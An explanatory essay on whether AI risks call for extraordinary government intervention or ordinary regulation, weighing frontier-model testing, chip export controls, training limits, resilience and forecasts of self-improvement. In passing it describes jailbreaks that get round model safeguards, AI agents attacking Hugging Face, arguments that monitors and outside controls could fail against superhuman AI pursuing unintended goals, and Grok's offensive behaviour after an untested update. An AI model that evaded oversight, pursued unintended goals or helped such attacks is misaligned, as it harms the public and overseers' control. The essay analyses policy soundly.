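# Whether AI risks call for extraordinary government intervention or can be handled by ordinary regulatory tools

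## What separates extraordinary intervention from ordinary regulation?

Governments regulate most technologies with familiar tools. Courts award damages to people injured by a product, agencies enforce rules for particular industries, and legislatures require companies to test their goods or publish information about them. People disagree about whether these tools are enough for artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers, company executives and politicians think that the most capable AI systems could help someone carry out a devastating attack, or could escape human control, and that governments therefore need powers over the AI industry that they don't normally exercise over private industries. Others agree that much of the danger is real but think that ordinary policy, done well, would handle it better.

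The dispute took its present form in the spring of 2026. In early April, the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) saw this as part of a wider shift among AI companies from speed to "paranoid caution". President Trump had revoked his predecessor's rules on safety testing on the first day of his second term, but after Mythos his officials began to discuss reviewing models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

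In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a "normal" technology. The term comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use it to mean that people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions", not that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. Thompson admired the essay and thought the economic evidence supported it, because growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. He also granted that new technologies usually bring bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a chaotic period before safety rules catch up.

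Thompson disagreed with them about the risks. AI models develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee, and he thought this set AI apart from earlier general-purpose technologies. He wrote that an abnormal technology "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Later that month, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such measures have greater downsides than their supporters admit. They preferred to invest in society's capacity to withstand attacks.

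### The systems and the dangers in dispute

The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers have trouble defining these models in a rule because the frontier keeps moving. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a computation threshold, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law and security publication Lawfare noted that no developer had used that much computation up to then.

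A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers, where staff can look for misuse, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with enough computing power, and once people have copies, no government can recall them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the world according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that what the public can already use is at most a few months behind the frontier. An order against a single American company therefore delays the spread of advanced capabilities for only a limited time.

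Developers build safeguards into their models so that the models refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets around these safeguards. Some jailbreaks work only for a narrow request, while a universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of forbidden tasks. This difference matters to regulators. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for its Fable 5 model, but said it suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a rule against releasing any model with any jailbreak would keep every model off the market.

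AI is also a dual-use technology, meaning that the same capability has beneficial and harmful uses. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help technicians repair it or help a criminal get in, so a government that restricts the model restricts both uses.

Three kinds of severe harm dominate the debate: cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control. In a cyberattack, the attacker would use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems faster than the owners can fix them. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. For a biological attack, a model might supply knowledge about making a dangerous pathogen, though the attacker would still need materials, equipment and the practical skill to use them. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, which could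 happen without an attacker.

In the usual account, people might lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI. This would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Thompson cited the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60 percent chance that AI would reach the threshold of self-improvement by 2028. By September, Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) described the fear of losing control as widely shared among the people who build the systems.

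### Three marks of an extraordinary measure

Thompson had not defined "extraordinary" regulation, so Kapoor and Narayanan supplied a three-part definition, which they apply to any powerful technology.

Extraordinary measures tend to be precautionary, meaning that they restrict an activity because people anticipate harm that no one has yet demonstrated. The case for banning superintelligence is precautionary. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) argued that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject all precaution, but they say it needs a stronger justification because the harm may never come or may come in a different form. They add that a precautionary measure is more extraordinary when a less restrictive one could deal with the same risk. This makes the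 definition depend partly on disputed facts, since someone who doubts that the milder measure would work will find the same restriction less extraordinary than Kapoor and Narayanan do.

Another mark of extraordinary intervention is that it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. When a government stops a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it, the restriction also falls on the company and its law-abiding customers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and takes the risks very seriously, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that government action differs in character from a company's voluntary steps because it can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He still thinks some government action is necessary.

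This second mark fits misuse much better than loss of control. If a developer loses control of its own system, no criminal customer is to blame, and a rule that restrains the developer restrains the party that would cause the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their reply about misuse, and their definition gives weaker grounds for calling a measure extraordinary when it is meant to stop a developer from losing control.

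Finally, extraordinary measures bypass the normal procedures that hold officials accountable to voters for restricting liberty. Officials instead act unilaterally, through emergency declarations or executive orders.

A measure can count as extraordinary without having all three marks. Kapoor and Narayanan treat them as a spectrum, so a measure needs a better justification the more marks it has and the more strongly it has them. This approach still allows governments to act. They place voluntary testing before release low on the scale because it could give defenders time to prepare for a new capability. They call export controls on AI chips "modest" because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods.

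### Six measures scored on the three marks

The scores below come from applying Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, except in the row on chips, where they gave their own verdict.

| Measure | Acts before harm is shown | Restricts people not directly responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Partly: it applies early but demands only information | Slightly: every developer has paperwork | No |
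| Damages suit | No: it follows an injury | No, unless a court makes a developer pay for a user's crime | No |
| Controls on chip exports | Yes | Yes: chip makers and their foreign customers | Partly: the executive writes the rules under a standing law |
| Mandatory testing with a power to block release | Yes | Yes for misuse, less so for loss of control | No, if a legislature creates it |
| Executive order that cuts off a released model | Yes, unless the model has already done harm | Yes: the developer and all lawful users | Yes |
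| Statutory ban on superintelligence | Yes | Partly: it restrains developers who might lose control, and everyone who would have used the AI | No |

The first two rows are the easy cases. A disclosure law lets a company release what it likes as long as it tells the public certain things. The economic commentator James Pethokoukis (2026) contrasts this approach with prior approval in the title of *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*.

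Chip controls are harder to classify. The US government has barred exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China since September 2022, and in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule to stop China from getting them through other countries, according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025). The Trump administration rescinded that rule on 13 May, two days before it was due to take effect, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA CEO Huang Backs AI Diffusion Rule Repeal, Calls It 'A Failure'*. Congress did not vote on either the worldwide rule or its repeal, but export controls usually work this way, so "partly" seems the fair score.

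The official label on a measure may mislead, as the case of model testing shows. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other partners receive them. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. According to the Internet Governance Project, critics replied that the scheme was voluntary in name only, because the government could retaliate against a company that refused and no leading AI company could risk ignoring it. If the critics are right, the scheme belongs nearer to the fourth row than its wording suggests.

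The last two rows show that the marks do not always occur together. A ban on superintelligence would be among the most drastic things a government could do to an industry. It might also cover AI already in use, which has the traits a bill now before Congress would outlaw, according to the bill's sponsors as reported in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). But if Congress passed the ban after hearings and a vote, it would have followed normal process. The Commerce Department's export-control directive of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut off two models for all users until the end of the month, affected far less than a ban would but has a stronger claim to all three marks.

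The number of marks a measure has therefore does not show how severe it is. Two of the marks concern what a measure does and to whom, and the third concerns how officials decided on it. People's objections divide the same way. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after contract negotiations failed, a designation it normally reserves for Chinese companies suspected of spying. Thompson (2026), in *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology*, called the step extraordinary and found it jarring. Two months later he argued for extraordinary regulation of AI. These positions are consistent, because a person can want strict limits on what AI companies sell and still object to an executive that punishes one of them over a contract.

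### Why drug approval seems ordinary

Drug and aircraft approval are awkward cases for the definition, because both are precautionary but hardly anyone calls them extraordinary. In the United States, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whether or not the medicine has hurt anyone. Similarly, as Lawfare pointed out, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies, and further rules cover pilots, maintenance and passenger behaviour.

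Part of the explanation is that a company that sells a harmful drug causes the harm itself, whereas an AI company whose model helps a stranger break into a network is less directly responsible. Another part is that people have lived with drug approval for generations, while software companies have mostly released their products without seeking approval. A legal scholar reviewing the "normal technology" idea for Jotwell took it to mean that society can govern AI through "normal order", without treating it as unprecedented. But unfamiliarity is a weak objection to a new rule, since drug approval was once unfamiliar too.

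A more serious objection is that extraordinary intervention lacks limits. Drug reviewers apply published standards to one product at a time, and a company can contest a refusal. According to the Internet Governance Project, critics of the 2026 federal reviews of AI models complained that the government had no written standards or well-defined criteria, kept its benchmarking classified and offered no appeal. Kapoor and Narayanan raise the same worry about powers that do not exist yet. They ask whether supporters of extraordinary measures would restrict open-weight models, require approval for every new release, or limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. If supporters cannot say, we can reasonably expect them to ask for more as AI becomes more capable. This is a fair criticism of Thompson's essay, which left the measures vague. It applies less to a bill that specifies which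 models it covers, what standard they must meet and who hears an appeal.

### Strong powers and emergency powers

Strong powers are also distinct from emergency powers. A power's strength depends on how much it lets the government compel or forbid. A permanent agency that could refuse a licence to any frontier model would hold a very strong power, but it could use that power under a statute, with published criteria and judicial review of its refusals. An emergency power is one that officials can invoke quickly, on their own finding that the danger is urgent, with most of the checks coming afterwards. It may be quite mild, such as a power to order companies to report security incidents daily for a month.

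Some laws are hard to classify as either ordinary or extraordinary. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 by normal process, but the act lets the president direct private industry for national defence without returning to Congress each time. Kapoor and Narayanan give its use on AI companies as an example of unilateral executive action. A defender could answer that Congress chose to delegate this power. That answer is more convincing the more closely the new use resembles what lawmakers had in mind in 1950, which did not include AI models.

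Whether a government uses emergency powers depends in part on how well it has prepared. The policy proposal *Radical Optionality* assumes that a transformative dual-use technology with large consequences for national security "will inevitably require some degree of government oversight". If so, officials can create the authority and hire the staff early, while there is time to argue about the limits. If they wait until the danger is obvious, they may have only emergency powers available, and they will be using them when overreaction is most likely. The policy writer Dean Ball had long feared that moment, and in Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, written after Mythos, he judged that "panic and overreaction are live risks".

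## Why do some people think AI risks are exceptional?

The case for giving governments exceptional powers over AI combines five claims. AI models develop abilities that their developers did not foresee. Attackers can use those abilities without waiting for AI to spread through the economy. Some of the harm would be permanent. The companies that build AI would not pay for most of the damage. And AI that improves itself could change the situation faster than a legislature can respond. Someone can accept two or three of these claims and reject the rest, and the claims support different measures.

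### Abilities that developers did not foresee

Regulators usually deal with a technology through its uses, with one set of rules for medical software and another for cars. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin argued that this is not enough for AI. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting during research and development. Their main reason is that models learn to do things in training that nobody programmed, so rules written for known uses will miss dangers from abilities nobody has discovered yet. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT as a language model, and people later found that it could play chess well.

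Another legal scholar, Noam Kolt, added in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that new abilities can appear suddenly. One model went from failing logic and mathematics questions to answering them almost perfectly just because its developers trained it for longer. Kolt compared such jumps to water freezing at a certain temperature. A model may also already have abilities that no one knows about because no one has tested for them.

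These surprises aren't necessarily a reason for restrictions. An official who must approve a model before release can test only for dangers that someone has thought of, and so may miss the same ones as the developer. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer defences that work whatever the source of the attack. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for instance, can screen orders whether or not the customer has used AI. Unforeseen abilities are a stronger reason to restrict a model when there is no such checkpoint between the model and the harm.

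### Attackers who need not wait

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly because companies must first build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. They accept that this delay does not protect against misuse, since an attacker can skip all of those steps. The claim about misuse is therefore the least disputed of the five.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay, that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption among lawful users too. Hospitals buy prediction software only after long meetings and staff training, but doctors began using ChatGPT on their own. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan had answered this kind of evidence by pointing out how little people used AI. About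 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

The best objection to the argument about misuse is that speed alone does not decide whether attackers or defenders win. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, these became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. This is less reassuring for organisations without security staff. A small hospital needs money and people to use a new defensive tool, so slow adoption leaves it exposed even as it protects jobs elsewhere. The case for treating misuse as an exceptional risk is therefore strongest for the months just after a new ability appears, when even a short delay before release would help defenders.

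### Harm that nobody can undo

Safety rules often follow accidents, as in Thompson's examples of coal mining and meatpacking. Learning this way works only if society can recover from each accident and correct the cause. The AI Futures Project wants governments to prepare for a world in which people get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. Because such disasters are possible, Kolt concluded that officials comparing the costs and benefits of AI rules should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

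Narayanan and Kapoor objected in their original essay that a catastrophic loss of control is a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show that the true risk is zero. Forecasters' probabilities for it rest on personal judgement, because there are no similar past events or precise model to calculate them from. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected warnings, because an AI system would have to perform reliably in less important decisions before anyone trusted it with important ones, and a badly flawed system would fail at that stage.

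The AI Futures Project replied that forecasts of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not call speculative, have the same weakness. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent and another quarter put it above 40 percent. The group added that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist. This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it does not settle how far a government may restrict people on such evidence, which is the subject of the precautionary principle.

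On warnings, the group pointed to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in the summer of 2025. The episode is evidence that companies don't always test carefully. But Grok's operators took it down and redeployed it, so the episode was also the kind of small, correctable failure that people can learn from.

### Companies that do not pay for the damage

Kolt reported that only about 2 percent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. Kolt traced the lack of safety work to a market failure, in which AI companies are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the cost of harms that spread across society.

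This is a good argument for regulating AI, but it doesn't make AI exceptional. A factory that pollutes a river also leaves others to bear the damage, and governments deal with factories through standards, taxes and lawsuits. Narayanan told the publisher O'Reilly that AI safety is likewise "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". Kolt's own proposals are compatible with this view. Kolt wants regulators to anticipate large-scale harm, use a varied set of strategies that can grow with the technology, and keep experimenting. Arbel and colleagues go further by calling for oversight before harm occurs, but they would combine it with legislation and lawsuits.

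Harm that companies don't pay for justifies stronger measures mainly when the harm is also irreversible. If a catastrophe does more damage than a company is worth, the company cannot fully compensate the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough.

### AI that improves itself faster than laws change

Thompson wrote that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The AI Futures Project disagrees with the "normal technology" view mainly over whether AI could transform itself. In 2025 the group expected recursive self-improvement to take hold within two to ten years and produce models so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

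Arguments from past technologies rely on the long gap between an invention and its effects, such as the decades electricity took to change the economy. According to the AI Futures Project, AI self-improvement could avoid this gap because it would happen inside the AI companies. These companies have staff who are skilled at using AI, face little regulation, and can use a new model in their own research without waiting for outside customers. AI could then become far more capable while hospitals and factories were still adopting older versions. The companies could use these more capable systems to get past the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing the officials who control permits.

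Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the real world limits how fast AI can learn. They said self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only gradually expose them to real roads. The AI Futures Project answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how little the software learned from each example, and better AI might need fewer examples. The group agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that automated research would increase gradually rather than in one decisive moment, but pointed out that exponential growth is also gradual and can be very fast.

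Narayanan and Kapoor rely on auditing, monitoring and other outside controls to keep AI safe. The AI Futures Project thinks these controls can work while AI is close to human ability but would fail against a system far more capable than the people watching it. It also thinks that using other AI to defend against such a system would not help if the defenders' AI were also pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Even so, the group described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", because both sides support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

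Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI research sped up without limit, because they think benefits and harms come mainly from deployment. This is persuasive for jobs and most products. It is less persuasive for loss of control, because a company that lets a model run its research has already deployed it, and the AI Futures Project expects loss of control to start with that kind of internal use.

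Another objection is that the loop may be too weak. Progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so each improvement in AI must speed up research enough to offset this. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the effect would have to be about five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. Naam still expected very rapid progress and acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

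### The forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach general human ability, although their median dates were somewhat later. Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

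The independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In the next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

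Karthik Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argued against this forecast on economic grounds in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli pointed out that METR studied the automation of AI research, and that an AI that excels at that work might still lack the data to master other fields. Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

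Tadepalli also doubted the staff polls that some analysts had used to explain METR's result. In October, Anthropic employees reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold gain would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their colleagues, which implies a gain of only about 1.3 times.

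These objections weaken the forecast of superintelligence by the end of 2027 more than they weaken the forecast of automated AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but both agreed that even the lower probability justifies a serious plan. Mowshowitz advises having a plan that works if the crucial events come in 2027 and does not fail if they come later, and this seems right for governments.

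### How governments could lose the ability to act

A government that decided to restrain AI might find that it had waited too long. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, examines which developments would take this choice away. He works out what governments would need if they later wanted to restrain AI, and his argument does not depend on whether they should do so today.

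Barnett's plan is an international limit on AI training. Governments would forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track newly made chips. They would also restrict research that undermined the limit and let rival countries check their compliance. The plan focuses on training because a company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and inspectors can find a huge data centre far more easily than thousands of small ones.

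The spread of hardware would make such a limit impossible to enforce. Most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make almost all the advanced chips. If smugglers and ordinary buyers spread enough of these chips to places that inspectors cannot reach, someone could use them for a secret training run. The number of chips out of reach matters more than their share of the total, so governments could lose control even while most chips remained easy to find. Barnett thinks this would be difficult to reverse.

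Progress in algorithms weakens the limit, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold. If a dangerous model needs 27,000 chips today, then after three years a developer could train it in the same time on 1,000 chips at the slower rate, or on a single chip at the faster rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller clusters until they could no longer keep up. They cannot withdraw a method once it is published, so Barnett rates this loss as almost impossible to reverse. New techniques for training one model across many separate clusters would make secret training runs even easier.

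Releasing a dangerous model would remove control over who runs it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once people had downloaded them, limits on training would not stop anyone from running that model, and officials would have to monitor every cluster able to run it. Barnett thinks the problem begins before release, because a company cannot reliably prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy.

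Political support could also disappear if society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, or rival states refuse inspections. Barnett thinks the companies' influence and the refusals could be reversed, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep mistrust.

Barnett recommends that governments start now by finding out where AI chips are and requiring new ones to report their location. He also recommends that they steer small buyers towards renting computing power, use export controls to keep chip manufacturing concentrated, fund research on telling training apart from ordinary use, and require companies to report capabilities and incidents. The United States and China should begin exchanging information. Barnett wants governments to act before the evidence is clear because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

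This argument holds up fairly well if the forecasts are wrong, because keeping an option open is useful even when the date is uncertain. Its weak point is the claim that the measures impose a relatively small burden. A chip that works only while it reports its location burdens every lawful owner, and small companies may have good reasons to own their hardware. Barnett also accepts that monitoring training matters less to governments that rely on liability or company reports.

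Kapoor and Narayanan also start from the rapid spread of AI capabilities, but conclude that governments should focus on defence. Their argument is stronger than Barnett's for models that people can already download, since it is too late to limit the training of those models. Barnett's is stronger for a model that no one has trained yet, especially if the fear is that its own developer could not control it.

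### Which claims support which measures

The table matches some proposed measures with the claims that each one needs.

| Measure | What its supporters must show | What they need not show |
|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure of test results | Companies have too little reason to reveal dangers | That any harm would be irreversible |
| Early access for defenders, with checks on other customers | Attackers could use a new ability before defenders are ready | That AI will improve itself |
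| Testing with a power to block release | Testers can find serious dangers, and withdrawing the model later would not be enough | That AI will improve itself |
| Tracking of AI chips | Governments may later need to limit training and could not build the means in time | That a limit is justified today |
| A limit on training | A model could cause grave harm before release, or nobody could contain it once it existed | That criminals would misuse it |
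| A standing power to act within days | Events could move faster than a legislature | That the action should be drastic |

Fear of misuse is most directly a reason to limit access to AI models. A company can screen its customers and let hospitals and software makers use a model first while it continues to train new ones. Someone worried about misuse needs a further reason to limit training, such as evidence that thieves will steal a model's weights whatever the company does.

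Loss of control could happen before a model has any customers, so people who fear it have reason to limit development itself. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan makes sense only to someone who fears loss of control and thinks self-improvement could happen soon.

The speed of AI development is a reason for governments to have quick procedures, but these need not be drastic. For example, a legislature could authorise an agency in advance to postpone an AI model's release for two weeks while hospitals repair their software. A treaty against large training runs would be far more drastic, and governments might need years to negotiate it.

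## Why do others think ordinary policy is enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary policy is enough because governments can intervene at many of the steps between a model and the harm it might cause. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. Supporters of exceptional powers base their case mainly on what AI models can do. The policy analyst Adam Thierer also wants governments to use ordinary tools, but he trusts markets more than Narayanan and Kapoor do and asks for much less public investment.

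### Inventing, applying and adopting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden jump in AI capabilities need not cause a sudden change in society.

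Their evidence comes largely from cautious organisations. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to a person, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it predicted in the tests were ones that doctors had already recognised.

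Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy it, so officials can set rules for hospitals, banks or cars without controlling research. They expect companies to neglect safety when others suffer the harm, but point out that regulation stopped this in meatpacking, steamboats and aviation. The self-driving car company Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, then lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that regulation has worked less well for social media, where regulators acted slowly and researchers still can't agree on how much harm the algorithms cause.

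In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argued that a technology can be normal and still have unpredictable effects. They noted that most observers did not expect chatbots to harm some users' mental health, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They concluded that governments should get better at reacting to surprises instead of trying to prevent every harm in advance.

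### When a drastic measure rests on a wrong forecast

If AI remains a tool, the main danger is that people and organisations will use it for their own ends, such as terrorism, undermining democracy or exploiting workers. In that case, restricting AI to a few closely monitored companies, which makes sense if it is about to become superintelligent, would make things worse. More products would depend on the same few models, and a single flaw could expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that much safety research needs.

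Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that releasing open models would help society if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They doubt that a compromise would work, so they look for robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Research funding, technical staff for government, transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection all meet this standard. Open releases and competition between regulators do not clearly meet it, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them "cautiously" and being ready to change course.

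Robustness is a sensible standard, but it doesn't favour inaction, because leaving the most advanced training unrestricted could also do great harm if the forecast behind that choice is wrong. The standard therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's list of useful policies better than it supports their rejection of everything else.

### Why misuse needs a separate argument

Attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations, so Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, known as the offence-defence balance.

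Narayanan and Kapoor begin with a weakness in the safeguards inside models. Suppose a criminal collects an employee's personal details from social media, asks a model for a persuasive email, and uses the email to steal the employee's password. A model that receives only the request for an email can't distinguish fraud from marketing, so its developer must either let the criminal have the email or make the model refuse honest marketers too. Narayanan and Kapoor think no amount of training will remove this problem, because the information that would reveal the fraud is outside the model.

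Those who think ordinary policy is enough would focus mainly on protecting the systems and people that cyberattacks target. Email filters, browser warnings, limits on what a program can do and staff training all work whether a person or an AI model wrote the message. Defenders can also use the same AI to search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does. If developers make their models useless for security work, defenders lose that help while determined attackers train models of their own.

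An incident in July 2026 gave some support to this warning. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. The frustration led Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations to form an alliance for sharing open security tools. But AI developers could also solve the problem by checking customers' identities and giving security staff fuller access, while keeping some limits for everyone else.

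### The comparison with automated bug-finding tools

In their 2026 reply to Thompson, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that society has already absorbed the change from unaided experts to tools that are "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities, without extraordinary intervention. They add that language models build on those tools. One such tool, a fuzzer, feeds huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs into other software and records what makes it crash. Another, a symbolic execution engine, works through the paths a program could take and looks for inputs that lead to an error. These free tools became a normal part of defence, and organisations that protect computer systems provided much of the money for them.

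Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier technological changes caused harm. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and worms did billions of dollars of damage. Companies and programmers responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and faster repairs, while computers and the internet stayed open to everyone. They think government help with security might have reduced the damage.

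The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent can do more of an attack itself than a fuzzer can. A fuzzer finds a flaw, but someone still has to work out how to exploit it, choose a victim and carry out the attack. In *Caleb Withers on the Cybersecurity Frontier in the Age of AI* (Frazier and Withers, 2025), Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, discussed how the most advanced models shift the balance towards attackers.

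Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved in this direction. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), they wrote that agents can carry out cyberattacks autonomously and may upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They were not certain, but thought the evidence justified urgent action. They also admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they had paid too little attention to how uneven its progress is across fields. The history of fuzzers is still good evidence that defenders can turn a powerful search tool to their advantage, but it is weaker evidence about attackers who can delegate an entire attack to an AI agent.

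### Building resilience against cyberattack

Resilience is society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. Most of the work has to happen before an attack. For computer systems, Kapoor and Narayanan's programme amounts to finding weaknesses, rewarding people who report them and making sure someone fixes them.

Red-teaming means having trusted testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Large technology companies already do this. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted red-teaming for schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government offices, which often can't do it themselves. They think the grants and other programmes that AI companies have started are important but too small.

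Companies use bug bounties to pay outside experts who report flaws privately, so that the companies can act before criminals learn of them. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend these payments beyond technology companies' products. A government could, for example, offer rewards for reporting flaws in the software that runs water pumps or stores school records.

None of this protects anyone until the software maker writes a repair and the owner installs it. These repairs may become the hardest part. If an AI tool finds a thousand flaws in a hospital's network in a week, two technical staff can't fix them all, and the hospital may be unable to switch off its machines for repairs. The government would need to pay for staff and replacement equipment as well as testing. It would also need to spread warnings quickly and help local organisations decide what to fix first. Kapoor and Narayanan say the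 programme would be far less burdensome than strict limits on AI, but they don't estimate the cost of either.

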